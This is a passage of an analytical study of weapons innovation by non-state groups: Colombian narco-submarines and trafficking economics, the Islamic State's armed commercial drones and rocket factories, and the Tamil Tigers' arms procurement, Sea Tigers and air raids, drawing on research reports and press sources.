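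Henry Shuldiner of InSight Crime, a research group that studies organised crime, told AFP that uncrewed vessels help traffickers because there is no crew to be captured and cooperate with the police, and because few people are willing to sail in what crews call coffins. Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military's Southern Command, estimates that the space saved by removing the crew could hold another $7 million worth of cocaine. That may be true of a full-sized vessel, but this one carried much less than the crewed boats already crossing the Atlantic. The technology was also fairly ordinary. A Colombian naval officer told Diálogo Américas that these craft use the same autopilots as pleasure yachts.

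### Who builds them

Guerrero concluded from Colombian Supreme Court extradition rulings and from police and military reports that narco-submarine builders are often independent of the people who own the cocaine. Either side may approach the other. One builder described in a plea bargain how he showed prospective clients blueprints, suggested places to build and launch, and told them about his earlier successes.

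The organisation Guerrero reconstructs had a yard on Colombia's southern Pacific coast and another in Ecuador. Its boss provided most of the money but left construction to a chief builder. Each yard had an administrator and a head of security. Mechanical and electrical engineers did some of the work, and craftsmen did much of the rest. Unlike Aum's weapons makers, the builders had their work checked by outsiders. A materials supplier who did not belong to the organisation checked the quality of the hulls at both yards, and the hired crewmen tested each vessel and told the builders what was wrong with it.

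Guerrero calls the wider pattern "dispersed peer innovation". Many small, competing groups each produce their own version of a shared idea, combining local craft with commercial equipment and keeping what works. A raid on one yard therefore removes one team and perhaps one design, while the others carry on. His evidence comes from people who were caught, and one organisation may not be typical, but the variety among captured vessels, even those from the same yard, fits his account well.

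The FARC's role is less clear. In her case study for Ackerman's comparison, Michelle Jacome Jaramillo credits the insurgents with the whole development, from disposable speedboats to reusable submarines that could carry more than 10 tonnes, and attributes it to their systematic search for information and expertise. *A Maritime Threat Assessment of Sea Based Criminal Organizations and Terrorist Operations* quotes Ted Poe, a congressman from Texas, who told the House in May 2011 that according to intelligence the FARC made these submarines. Guerrero treats the FARC account as one of several origin stories, including one in which the drug lord Pablo Escobar got the idea from a James Bond film, and suspects that the truth is more ordinary.

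The FARC had a strong presence on the Pacific coast, as did trafficking groups such as the Rastrojos, so builders there probably needed somebody's protection. But a group could protect or pay for a yard without knowing how to build. The years after the peace agreement offer a partial test of whether the skill belonged mainly to the FARC. Stryker writes in *Narcosubmarines* that more than 7,000 former fighters had entered transition camps a year after the agreement was ratified. If the skill had been mainly theirs, construction should have fallen off, yet Woolston and Shuldiner (2025) report in *Under the Radar* that the authorities intercepted a near-record number of vessels in 2024. Some former or dissident FARC members may have kept building, but the trade evidently did not need the organisation. START's summary of the case study warns that the FARC could share its capability with other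 dangerous groups, but if Guerrero is right, those groups could hire a builder themselves.

### How many vessels a trafficker can afford to lose

Suppose a voyage costs C, including the boat, the crew and the cocaine, and the cargo sells for V if it arrives. If a share p of voyages fails, the average profit per voyage is (1 − p)V − C, which is positive as long as p is below 1 − C/V. With illustrative values of $10 million for C and $60 million for V, the business is profitable as long as fewer than five in six voyages fail.

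The published figures are even more favourable. Ramirez and Bunker value cocaine at about $20 million a tonne and estimate the cost of each kind of vessel. The last column of the table includes only the cost of building the vessel.

| Vessel | Building cost | Cargo value | Share of voyages that could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-submersible (strict sense) | About $1 million | $40 million | 97.5% |
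| Low-profile vessel | $0.75–1 million | $200 million | At least 99.5% |
| Submarine | $2–4 million | $200 million | 98–99% |

AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports a similar Colombian navy estimate of just below $1 million for the average boat. These percentages make the voyages look more profitable than they are, because they leave out the cost of the cocaine, the crew and the fuel. JIATF-South had documented 214 semi-submersible voyages by June 2012, and the authorities had disrupted 45 of them, or 21%. At that rate, a voyage with a $200 million cargo is profitable on average unless it costs more than $158 million in total. To reach that total, the cocaine would have to cost over $15 million a tonne at source, and it costs a small fraction of that in Colombia. The voyages would still be profitable at half the sale price.

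The 21% figure is rough because it leaves out undetected voyages, which would lower the interception rate, and accidental sinkings, which would raise total losses. Guerrero points out that nobody knows how many vessels have sunk. But for total losses to reach the illustrative limit of five in six, nearly four-fifths of the vessels that the authorities missed would have to sink.

An average also doesn't show who bears the losses. A large trafficking group can spread them over many voyages, while a small investor with a share in one boat may be ruined. The crew of a lost vessel go to prison or drown, and the formula includes this only as part of C.

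### Why the simple design lasted

Building cost alone does not explain why submarines remained so rare. On Ramirez and Bunker's figures, a submarine costs at most about $3 million more than a low-profile vessel and carries the same $200 million cargo. Reducing the share of cargo lost by less than two percentage points would cover the difference, so traffickers had good reason to try to build submarines, and they did try.

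Traffickers seem to have run short of people who could build submarines. Guerrero says the submarines of 2010 and 2011 required expert knowledge that is difficult to pass on, whereas many people on the coast already knew how to build a boat. Submarines also take longer to build, which gives the authorities more time to find the yard. They found the Facatativá submarine unfinished and captured both of the later ones at or near where they were built.

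Staying underwater also helps smugglers little when the navy can't chase the ones it has already noticed. General John Kelly, then head of US Southern Command, told the Senate in March 2014 that a shortage of ships and aircraft left him unable to pursue 74% of suspected maritime drug trafficking.

Cocaine has since become more plentiful, which further weakens the case for submarines. The calculation above counts a lost cargo at its full sale price, which makes sense if cocaine is scarce. The Week's *Narco subs are helping to fuel a global cocaine surge* cites a UN estimate that Colombia produces 3,000 tons a year, about eight times its output in 2012, and quotes a former head of operations at the US Drug Enforcement Administration who says that losing drugs no longer matters to traffickers. If a trafficker can replace a lost shipment for $10 million, a submarine that costs $3 million more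 has to reduce losses by thirty percentage points to recover the extra cost. That is more than the entire interception rate that JIATF-South recorded, so the trafficker would do better to buy more cheap boats than one good submarine.

### What interdiction has changed

Pressure from navies shaped the vessels traffickers used. In the 1990s Colombia acquired radar and faster patrol boats and signed an agreement with the United States on policing the sea. This made speedboats riskier and low-profile vessels more attractive. After navies learned to find the low-profile vessels, traffickers responded in 2009 by sending hundreds of small boats close along the coast, each carrying 100 to 200 kg. According to Small Wars Journal, scholars call this the balloon effect because squeezing one route pushes traffic into another.

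Law enforcement also adapted. Crews used to sink their vessels to destroy the evidence, so in 2008 the US Congress made it a crime to operate a stateless vessel of this kind to evade detection, whether or not it carries drugs. Conventional patrols still catch a lot of cocaine. According to The Watch's *U.S. Coast Guard stymies smuggling in eastern Pacific* (2026), the Coast Guard seized nearly 91 tonnes and caught 150 suspected smugglers between August 2025 and the following spring. However, that is only about 3% of what Colombia produces in a year.

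Since September 2025 the US military has also destroyed suspected smuggling boats and killed people on board. By 30 November 2026 it had killed at least 246 people in more than 70 disclosed strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. At least one strike hit a semi-submersible. Infobae reports that a missile struck it in the Caribbean on 16 October 2025 and killed two of the crew. The United States sent the two survivors home, one to Colombia and one to Ecuador. Prosecutors in Ecuador released the survivor sent there because nobody had reported a crime.

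The Trump administration says that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the strikes reduce the supply of drugs, but it has published little evidence. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote that the strikes may be crimes against humanity. He also said, according to The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026), that cocaine seizures at the US border have stayed steady. This is evidence against a large effect on supply, though seizures also depend on how hard the police search.

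The loss-rate calculation also suggests that the strikes have a small effect. Seventy strikes in fifteen months is about five a month, and those were spread across all kinds of vessels in two seas, including speedboats. JIATF-South counted up to 60 voyages by semi-submersibles alone in 2009. A strike also leaves investigators with less evidence than a capture. Morris explains that after a capture they try to trace the vessel to its yard and arrest the designers and builders, which is difficult when the boat has sunk and its crew are dead. The danger gives traffickers another reason to use uncrewed vessels, but they were already testing one five months before the first strike.

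## How the Islamic State turned commercial goods into weapons

Colombian traffickers had to build their own vessels because no one sold boats designed for smuggling cocaine across an ocean. The Islamic State could buy small drones from hobby shops and websites, and in 2017 it used them to bomb soldiers in Iraq and Syria. It also ran factories that made thousands of rockets and mortar rounds, largely from goods bought on the open market. The factories were a much larger undertaking than the drones, though the drones got most of the attention.

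### From scouting to bombing

The group had been interested in drones since at least 2013. It used them to watch its enemies, film its attacks and correct the aim of other weapons. Kurdish forces reported that it tried to attack them with an explosive drone in December 2015. According to International Review's *Islamic State's armed drone program*, two more attempts failed in October 2016 before a third killed two Kurdish soldiers and wounded two French ones. The Kurdish soldiers, the first people the group killed with a drone, had taken a downed drone back to their base to inspect it, and a bomb hidden inside exploded. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research group at the US Military Academy, pointed out that this trick would only work occasionally.

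The Islamic State also dropped bombs from drones, which did not depend on such a trick. The US military reported on 12 January 2017 that the group was doing this to Iraqi troops in Mosul, and on 24 January the group released a video with nearly a dozen examples. The video was propaganda, so it left out the misses and the drones that Iraqi and US forces had shot down.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) has the best collection of figures, compiled from military statements, press reports and court records.

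| Period | Reported activity |
| --- | --- |
| January 2017 | About one drone a day, according to the US-led coalition |
| One day in early 2017 | 70 drones within 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point |
| Spring 2017 | 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria |
| June 2017 | 15 or 16 attacks a day near Raqqa, according to a soldier there |
| September 2017 | Seven drone sightings in the whole month |

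These figures measure different things. The soldier's estimate works out to about 450 attacks a month in one area, several times the spring figure for both countries together. He may have exaggerated, or the monthly counts may have missed many attacks. Neither problem is large enough to explain the fall in attacks by September.

General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt" on the day of the 70 drones, because the troops could only shoot back with small arms. But the bombs killed few people. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen, or roughly one death for every 20 to 40 attacks if the group carried out 60 to 100 attacks a month for five months. Injuries were far more common. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone received at least ten drone victims a day.

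### What the group added to the drone

Drone manufacturers had already solved the hard engineering problems of keeping a small aircraft steady, sending live video to its pilot and doing both at a price hobbyists could afford. The Islamic State added cheap parts that let a drone carry and release a small bomb. A drone industry representative told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could put together the kind of equipment the group was ordering.

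Rassler therefore attributes the achievement to the creative use of many cheap, replaceable devices rather than to their sophistication. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage argue in *The Islamic State Drone Program* that the group innovated mainly by using drones for propaganda. The low death toll gives their argument some support, since a video of one accurate hit could frighten many more people than the bomb could harm. However, Thomas's account suggests that the drones also had a real military effect for a short time.

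The Islamic State's modified commercial drones narrowed its gap with states in air power, but only close to the ground. Coalition aircraft still controlled the sky above and could bomb the places where the group stored and modified its drones.

### The Mosul documents

Vera Mironova, a Harvard research fellow travelling with an Iraqi army unit, obtained 21 of the group's internal papers from a building near Mosul University. They seem to date from 2015, and the Combating Terrorism Center believes they are genuine. Eleven are equipment lists or purchase requests, six are receipts or purchase forms, two are permission documents and two are reports on drone flights.

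The flight reports give the most detail about how the programme worked. After each mission, the operators had to complete a four-page form covering its type and location, the people involved, the state of the equipment and whether the mission had succeeded. The form's six mission types included two kinds of attack, "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane", so the group was planning to arm its drones about a year before it killed anyone with one.

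Both completed forms record training flights. They come from different provinces but use the same template, which suggests a central programme rather than a few local enthusiasts. The drone unit belonged to a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked this committee to give his own drone brigade whatever it needed.

The purchase lists contain mostly ordinary items such as cameras, memory cards and spare propellers. Some give prices to the cent, probably because somebody copied them from a website. The lists include fixed-wing aircraft bodies but no quadcopters, the small four-rotor type that later did most of the bombing, so either the group changed its plans after 2015 or it bought its quadcopters through another office. The twenty-one papers are surely a tiny part of the programme's records, and a form only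 proves that somebody wanted pilots to report this way, not that most of them did.

### The buyers

Some of the parts came through Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who ran several IT companies from Wales with his brother, Ataul Haque Sobuj. Rassler reconstructed their purchases from evidence in a US terrorism trial. Between October 2014 and August 2015, the brothers' companies bought drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada, often under invented names. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed the same $1,376 order with one firm twelve times. He had the goods sent to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State then held. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, thinks the group wanted these early purchases for a project to defend itself against American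 drones.

A few sellers and officials did intervene. One firm cancelled an order because the delivery address did not match the payment account, and Turkish authorities held up another shipment and returned it. In December 2015 a drone strike near Raqqa killed Sujan, and within days police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates. But Sobuj had already moved to Spain. Spanish police said he set up another company there and kept using the same suppliers and contacts until his arrest in September 2017.

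Other buyers were also acquiring drones. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that sends investigators to war zones to trace weapons, tracked nine captured drones back to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of these retailers had supplied the brothers. Rassler's total of at least 16 companies in at least seven countries combines these two small samples, so the full number was probably higher.

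The sellers were spread around the world, but much of what they sold passed through the same few places on the Turkish border. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) found that one family in Şanlıurfa had bought or received drone parts, surveillance equipment and a chemical that the Islamic State used in explosives. Some orders were plainly odd. A small mobile phone shop bought six tonnes of the chemical, and a fertiliser dealer and an associate paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes of a food additive. The investigators found no evidence that these traders knew who the final customer was.

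Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, said in DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020) that the Turkish government at first let the jihadists do as they pleased because they did not attack Turkey and were fighting the Kurds. He said its attitude changed only around 2015. If he is right, the supply lines depended partly on Turkey's tolerance, even though Turkey gave the group nothing.

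### Factories with inspectors

The Islamic State wanted its own arms industry from early on. HSToday quotes a planning document in which one of the group's ideologues called for factories to free it from the "monopoly of arms dealers".

Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) describes six Islamic State weapons plants that investigators examined in November 2016, during six days with Iraqi forces on the eastern edge of Mosul. The plants ranged from a workshop of about 30 square metres to a foundry of about 10,000. The investigators recorded more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of production, and over 500 finished rounds that Iraqi forces had recovered from the battlefield. Workers had made most of the finished rounds in October 2016, when the battle for the city had already begun. The investigators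 inferred that total output must run into the tens of thousands. They were extrapolating from a few sites, but the estimate seems reasonable given how many unfinished rounds those six plants held.

Each plant handled one or a few stages of the work and then passed the product on to another. Parts from one workshop had to fit parts from another, so the group set up a Central Organisation for Standardisation and Quality Control. It issued specifications and placed inspectors in every plant, who labelled the items that passed. The investigators measured the weapons and found that most matched the specifications to a tenth of a millimetre. In *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*, Matthias von Hein quotes the head of the investigators' organisation calling the quality "way beyond what we have seen before" from an insurgent force.

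Islamic State factory managers had to sign forms with columns for the number of items inspectors had rejected and the reasons production had stopped. Aum Shinrikyo had nothing like this, and its senior members hid their failures from Asahara. The copies from Mosul were blank templates, and some managers may well have filled them in dishonestly, but the measurements suggest that the system worked.

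The group may have taken time to reach that standard. Damien Spleeters, who investigated the factories for Conflict Armament Research, writes in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center that the group researched and tested its rockets in 2015 before mass-producing them. He also describes Haisem Zahab, an Australian who sent the group technical reports from his home and later received a nine-year prison sentence. In one message, Zahab complained that the people at the other end sent poor measurements and unreliable data. His research ended in April 2016, and the specifications that investigators saw in Mosul date from that July, so the group could have become more precise in between. Zahab's contact had also asked him why he wasn't there in person. Nobody has shown that the group used his designs.

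### How much depended on holding cities

The Islamic State could hardly have run these factories without controlling cities. A foundry of 10,000 square metres is impossible to hide from the police, but in these cities the group did the policing itself. It could also take over existing buildings and equipment. South of Mosul, it made rockets in a former cement factory, where Spleeters photographed a large metal lathe and other machine tools. Mosul had well over a million people and probably supplied trained machinists too.

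Even so, local production never made the group self-sufficient. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the group relied heavily on supplies from outside its territory until at least 2016, and that some components had left factories in Europe or Asia as little as six months before troops captured them in finished weapons. It traced most of the chemicals to the Turkish domestic market. The group no longer depended on the arms dealers its ideologue had complained about, but it still needed wholesalers of ordinary chemicals.

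The Islamic State needed territory less for drones, since a few people with a workbench and an internet connection could prepare one. But to carry out a hundred attacks a month, the group had to train pilots, store and repair aircraft, and replace the ones it lost. Rassler calls control of territory a critical factor in reaching that scale.

The group also had more ambitious plans. It bought technical drawings for an engine to power large, fast drones, and it contracted suppliers for an automated anti-aircraft system. But it fought its campaign over Mosul with small commercial drones, and the weapons its factories made in quantity were rockets and mortar rounds, which armies have had for generations. Better organisation let the group make many more of these weapons but did not give it aircraft or modern air defences.

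### What ended the advantage

Several things happened at about the same time in 2017, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, though the order of events helps a little.

Manufacturers could use software to restrict drones they had already sold. By late April DJI, whose products the group used, had created software no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria, and in May it announced that drones would barely fly unless their owners registered them online. A capable programmer could probably get around these limits, and they did not affect homemade drones. The soldier near Raqqa was still reporting daily attacks in June, so software restrictions alone did not end the campaign.

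Jamming and other defences arrived more slowly. Armies had already spent years jamming the radio triggers of roadside bombs, but they did not have enough equipment against small drones when the bombing began. The Pentagon started a $700 million crash programme to counter drones from the Islamic State, Iran, China and others, so the total overstates what it spent against the group alone. Files from Mosul suggest that the group was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Rassler notes that each defensive system protects only the area around it, so an attacker can go elsewhere.

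Arrests explain little of the decline in drone use. The first round came in December 2015, more than a year before the peak, and the second came on 22 September 2017, when hardly any drones were still being seen.

The remaining explanations for the decline in drone use are the loss of territory and bombing. Over the summer of 2017, US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who the military said had obtained, armed or distributed drones. The group lost Mosul in July. By September, monthly sightings had fallen to seven, which fits the view that the campaign depended on places where people could work undisturbed. The loss of territory also ended production at the factories around Mosul. By 2020, Jassim Mohamad, a terrorism researcher, told DW that the group probably had no advanced technology left, because it needs stable infrastructure. His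 information came from the Iraqi government, which had an interest in saying so.

### How armed drones spread

The Islamic State lost its drone programme, but the idea spread to other forces. Iraqi government forces were among the first to copy it, and were dropping bombs from commercial drones by April 2017. Fighters linked to the Islamic State flew drones in Libya, Yemen and the Philippines, at least for surveillance. Some other groups received drones from Iran, so they did not need to improvise.

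In October 2017 Mexican authorities arrested four men in Guanajuato, a state where several cartels were fighting for control, and found a commercial drone rigged to drop an explosive. The authorities did not say which group the men belonged to, if any. Rassler thinks the men were probably copying the Islamic State without any interest in its ideology. Mexican cartels and jihadist insurgents in the Sahel have since used armed drones.

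The attack closest to the Islamic State's methods took place in Syria in January 2018, when an unidentified rebel group sent 13 drones with small bombs against two Russian bases, Khmeimim and Tartus (Ware 2019, *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*). The rebels had built the drones themselves, so a manufacturer's no-fly zone would probably not have stopped them.

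## How the Tamil Tigers equipped a navy and an air wing

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), better known as the Tamil Tigers, fought on an island, so anything they could not make or capture had to arrive by sea, whereas the Islamic State got much of what it needed by road through Turkey. To bring in supplies, the Tigers ran a buying network that reached several continents, a small fleet of merchant ships, and a force of armed speedboats that destroyed a large share of Sri Lanka's navy. In 2007 they began to bomb government targets from light aircraft. Two years later Sri Lanka had defeated the organisation and killed its leader.

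### A rebel government on the coast

Velupillai Prabhakaran founded the LTTE in 1976 to win an independent state in the north and east of Sri Lanka for the Tamils, a minority in a majority-Sinhalese country. *A Guerilla War At Sea* (Povlock, 2011) dates the civil war from July 1983, when the LTTE killed 13 soldiers in an ambush and 2,000 to 3,000 people died in the anti-Tamil riots that followed. Many Tamils fled abroad, and this diaspora later paid for much of the war.

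India trained and armed the Tigers until 1987, then sent troops to the island who ended up fighting them. After India withdrew those troops in 1990, the Tigers took over much of the north and east. START describes them as a de facto government there, though they shared some of the governing with local officials. They lost the Jaffna peninsula, the centre of Tamil life, in the winter of 1995–96, but kept other stretches of coast backed by jungle. This territory gave them fishing villages to recruit from, beaches for launching boats and room for hidden workshops. A 2002 ceasefire left them in control of most of it, and they used the next four years to rearm.

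### Donors and businesses abroad

*Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam's (LTTE) International Organization and Operations* (Chalk, 1999) estimates that after the group lost Jaffna, 80 to 90 per cent of its war funds came from overseas. Povlock puts the share at 90 to 95 per cent. Chalk got his figure from Sri Lankan officials, who wanted foreign governments to stop the fundraising, but an Australian police analyst and a journalist told him much the same.

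Many donors believed in the cause. By some estimates, one doctor in the United States pledged as much as $4 million over a decade. Other people paid because the LTTE helped them find work, housing or identity papers, and collectors sometimes used threats or violence. The group also owned legitimate businesses and diverted charitable donations meant for relief work in Sri Lanka. A senior Sri Lankan diplomat claimed that drugs brought in far more than donations, but Chalk found no definitive proof that the LTTE had a policy of trafficking them.

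In the late 1990s the LTTE asked Tamil families in Britain, Canada and Australia for up to $1,000 each. Canada alone had about 200,000 Tamils, or perhaps 50,000 families of four. If one in five of those families had paid the full $1,000, the group would have collected $10 million. That would have bought more than 100,000 mortar bombs at the price Sri Lanka's army agreed to pay in 1997.

### Buyers and forged papers

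Prabhakaran gave the job of buying weapons to Kumaran Pathmanathan, known as KP, who had more than twenty passports. According to Chalk, most members of the "KP Department" had no military training. They learned forgery, freight shipping and investing instead, which suited the work, since it was mostly trade and paperwork. Singapore and Hong Kong were the network's communications hub, and much of the material passed through Thailand before its final voyage.

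A legal arms seller normally asks for an end-user certificate, in which a government confirms that its own forces will receive the goods. In August 1994 an LTTE front company in Bangladesh used a forged certificate naming the Bangladeshi military to obtain 60 tons of explosives from a Ukrainian factory. One of the group's freighters carried them to Sri Lanka. In January 1996 the LTTE used less than half a ton of the explosives in a truck bomb at the central bank in Colombo.

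In 1997 the network took a shipment meant for the Sri Lankan army. The defence ministry had ordered 32,400 mortar bombs from a state-owned company in Zimbabwe for $3 million. Chalk writes that the LTTE apparently bribed a subcontractor, who let an LTTE freighter collect the cargo in Mozambique and assured the ministry that the bombs were on their way. The US embassy then received a fax claiming that the Tigers had hijacked the ship. Povlock also describes an interception at sea. Chalk's version is probably right, since investigators traced the ship's ownership to the LTTE, which would have had no need to hijack it.

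Nobody has fully established who the suppliers were. Rediff's *Ukraine, China supplied arms to LTTE* quotes Karuna, a former LTTE commander who had become a government minister, as saying that the group tried to buy from North Korea but never succeeded. In the same report, unnamed military sources say that the LTTE obtained Chinese arms with North Korean end-user certificates. Both statements could be true if the North Koreans supplied only the certificates.

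### The merchant fleet

The LTTE chartered ships for its cargoes until this became risky, then bought a second-hand freighter from a shipping magnate in Mumbai, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The dynamics of LTTE's commercial maritime infrastructure*. Myanmar's government let it set up a small shipping base in the Irrawaddy delta. The fleet grew to five or six small freighters, which belonged on paper to dummy companies in Bangladesh, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong. By 1999 Chalk put the fleet at ten or more ships.

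About 95 per cent of the time the ships carried ordinary goods such as tea, rice and cement. The Observer Research Foundation says this trade served as cover for the arms shipments. It also earned money, so the Tigers probably did not need donors to pay for the fleet's upkeep.

In the last stage of delivery, a freighter waited far out in the Indian Ocean until it could pass its cargo to fishing trawlers, and armed speedboats escorted the trawlers to the coast. The LTTE therefore needed a naval force to protect the end of its supply line.

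### What the Sea Tigers built and what they bought

Prabhakaran created that force, the Sea Tigers, in 1984, after government patrol boats had sunk or captured many of the craft bringing weapons from India. At its peak it had more than 3,000 members, about 30 per cent of them women, and its own boatbuilding section, naval school and radar unit. Many recruits came from fishing communities and already knew the sea. According to Povlock, unemployed Tamil engineering graduates designed the boats. Government rules on language and university places had made it hard for educated Tamils to find work.

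The boats had fibreglass hulls and came in four main types.

| Type | Crew | Top speed | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thrikka | 4 | 45 knots | Carrying divers |
| Sudai | 6 | 10 knots | Attacking naval vessels |
| Muraj | 10 or more | 45 knots | Attacking naval vessels, landing fighters |
| Idayan | 2 | 45 knots | Suicide attacks |

Chalk, Povlock and *Sri Lanka learns to counter Sea Tigers' swarm tactics* (Fish, 2009) give nearly the same list. All three put the Sudai's speed at 10 knots, which seems far too slow for attacking a patrol boat, so they may be repeating a mistake from one source.

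The Tigers built their own hulls but bought the parts that required industrial manufacturing. Singapore was their favourite market for outboard motors, electronics and diving gear. They also used at least one patrol boat captured from the Sri Lankan navy. On land, their workshops had produced a missile by 1990 that could fly about a kilometre, and one member boasted that no other armed group would be able to match it by 2000. The group turned to corrupt officials and insurgents in Cambodia for guided anti-aircraft missiles.

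The Sea Tigers had less success underwater. They built floating mines, boats that ran almost submerged and one-man semi-submersible "human torpedoes", but their attempts to build or buy miniature submarines failed. In *LTTE Sea Tigers sneak attack craft and midget subs*, Sutton calls some of the group's craft crude and others seemingly ineffective, but considers many more potent. Povlock writes that only the army's final offensives kept the Sea Tigers from getting a submersible. He offers little support for this, and the failures he himself describes suggest that they were not close to getting one.

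### Results against the navy

Sea Tiger gunboats attacked in groups that included suicide boats, which looked the same from a distance. Fish lists at least twelve fast attack craft, the Sri Lankan navy's main fighting boats, among the vessels sunk. In September 1994 the Sea Tigers sank the navy's largest warship. *Sri Lanka Navy*, a profile on the defence website GlobalSecurity, says that the Sea Tigers destroyed between a third and half of the navy's coastal fleet after 1984, while Povlock gives the same share for the 1990s alone. The exact fraction is therefore doubtful, but the losses were clearly severe.

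Individual attacks often went badly. A suicide raid on Colombo in April 1996 killed only the attackers. On 11 May 2006 the Sea Tigers attacked a convoy that included a transport carrying 710 soldiers. They killed 17 sailors and destroyed one navy boat, but are thought to have lost at least five vessels and as many as 40 fighters, according to OODA Loop (2006).

The boats had their largest effect when they supported operations on land. In 1996 the LTTE overran the army base at Mullaitivu on the north-east coast. Sea Tigers landed on the beaches during the assault and then held off ships bringing reinforcements. Chalk reports that the attack killed 1,400 soldiers and support troops and that the LTTE captured arms worth about $70 million, more than twenty times the price of the mortar bombs from Zimbabwe.

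Povlock thinks these activities reinforced each other. The Sea Tigers brought in weapons, the LTTE won battles with them, and videos of the battles persuaded Tamils abroad to give more money. For more than a decade the LTTE matched the Sri Lankan navy in shallow water near its own coast. But that navy was weak, and had begun the war as a largely ceremonial force with fishery and rescue duties.

### The air raids of 2007 to 2009

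The LTTE had boasted of an air force since 1995, but Airforce Technology notes that no evidence of one appeared until March 2007. On 26 March, a light aircraft dropped three bombs on the Sri Lankan air force's main base, next to the international airport near Colombo. Outlook India reports that two exploded, killing three airmen and injuring about 15 people.

The group flew Zlins, small Czech propeller aircraft, and estimates of how many it had range from two to five. According to Dawn's *Tigers air raids pose questions* (2007), it had apparently smuggled them in. Vice-Admiral Wasantha Karannagoda, who commanded the Sri Lankan navy, later told Fish that the LTTE's supply ships had carried aircraft. The Tigers adapted the planes to carry bombs, found pilots and flew from hidden airstrips, but the manufacturer had done the difficult engineering, as with the Islamic State's drones.

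The raids got a lot of attention. After the first three, Jayasinghe (2007) wrote in *Flying Tigers Hold Sri Lanka To Ransom* that they had "badly shaken an entire country". In *Low-Tech Air Force Grounds High-Tech Air Force*, Schneier shared a press story that claimed the small planes had grounded Sri Lanka's powerful air force.

The Tigers' air raids did little physical damage. Defense Industry Daily's *Sri Lanka* found that the early raids had more effect through the reactions they provoked. An attack on oil facilities near Colombo in April 2007 led to a blackout, during which the defenders mistakenly targeted a passenger jet, and the raids threatened a tourist trade worth $410 million a year. To defend against a handful of civilian planes, the government also had to set up a radar network and better protect its air bases, according to Weapons and Warfare.

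The LTTE could not keep up the pace of its first weeks of air attacks. *Facts about air wing of Tamil Tigers* (2009), a fact list on the blog Defense Technology News, lists ten attacks. The first three came in little more than a month, and the other seven came over the next 21 months or so. Those seven included raids on a power station in Colombo and an army base on the same night in October 2008. On 20 February 2009 the Sri Lankan air force shot down the last two LTTE aircraft over Colombo and the area around the airport.

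The air wing had little military effect, and Povlock calls its attacks "at most a nuisance". An earlier ground attack did far more damage. In July 2001, LTTE suicide fighters attacked Colombo's airport and destroyed eight air force jets and three civilian aircraft. Povlock says that tourism fell by 90 per cent in the following months.

### Bans and arrests abroad

The United States listed the LTTE as a foreign terrorist organisation on 8 October 1997, according to 9BR Chambers' *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam*. Chalk thought at the time that the group could easily evade such bans by working through cultural and social organisations under other names. Governments became less tolerant after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain froze LTTE assets that year, and the European Union listed the group as terrorist in May 2006.

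In August 2006 the United States Attorney's Office announced charges against people it accused of buying military equipment for the LTTE, raising money and laundering it through front charities. It also alleged that some of them had conspired to bribe officials to take the group off the US list of terrorist organizations.

These measures probably made buying slower and more expensive but did not stop it. The LTTE rearmed and acquired its aircraft after the American ban and the British freeze. Malaysia arrested Pathmanathan himself only after the war had ended.

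### The sinking of the supply ships

The network had survived losing ships before. Chalk lists four that sank between 1992 and 1997, one because it capsized. In 2006 the Sri Lankan navy began to hunt the fleet systematically. Fish reports that within the year it destroyed 11 of the trawlers that carried cargo ashore, but found it difficult to pick them out among hundreds of fishing vessels. It therefore went after the freighters.

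| Date | Freighters sunk | Distance from Sri Lanka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 September 2006 | 1 | 120 nautical miles |
| February and March 2007 | 3 | Up to almost 900 nautical miles |
| 10–11 September 2007 | 3 | 1,620 nautical miles |
| 7 October 2007 | 1 | In the same region |

The LTTE moved its freighters farther away after each loss, and the Sri Lankan navy followed them almost to Australian waters. The navy had no frigates, so it sent three offshore patrol vessels, supported by old tankers, merchant ships and trawlers. Finding the freighters was harder than sinking them. Povlock says intelligence from India, which had once armed the LTTE, was essential for finding them, and notes that other writers credit American satellites.

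Donors in many countries and front companies in several supported the LTTE's purchases, but about eight ships carried the goods to Sri Lanka. Although the Sri Lankan navy could never have tracked down every donor, it sank the ships in thirteen months.

### How the navy copied the Sea Tigers

Near the coast, the Sri Lankan navy copied the Sea Tigers' methods. Small Wars Journal credits Karannagoda with the idea of using small, fast boats in large numbers. Navy engineers designed three types of fibreglass boat, and a yard could finish one in 45 days. The navy built hundreds of them and created two special units to crew them. In some battles it could bring up to 60 boats against a Sea Tiger force of perhaps 25.

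Fish counts 21 encounters between the two sides in 2006, 11 in 2007 and four in 2008. The new boats may not explain the whole decline, since the army was also capturing Sea Tiger bases and the air force was bombing their boatyards. Unlike the Sea Tigers, the navy could replace its losses. It eventually had 48,000 people, and even without the third or more who guarded recaptured territory, it was about ten times the size of the Sea Tigers at their peak. The LTTE used the small boats first, but the government copied them and could build far more.

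### How much the loss of supplies mattered

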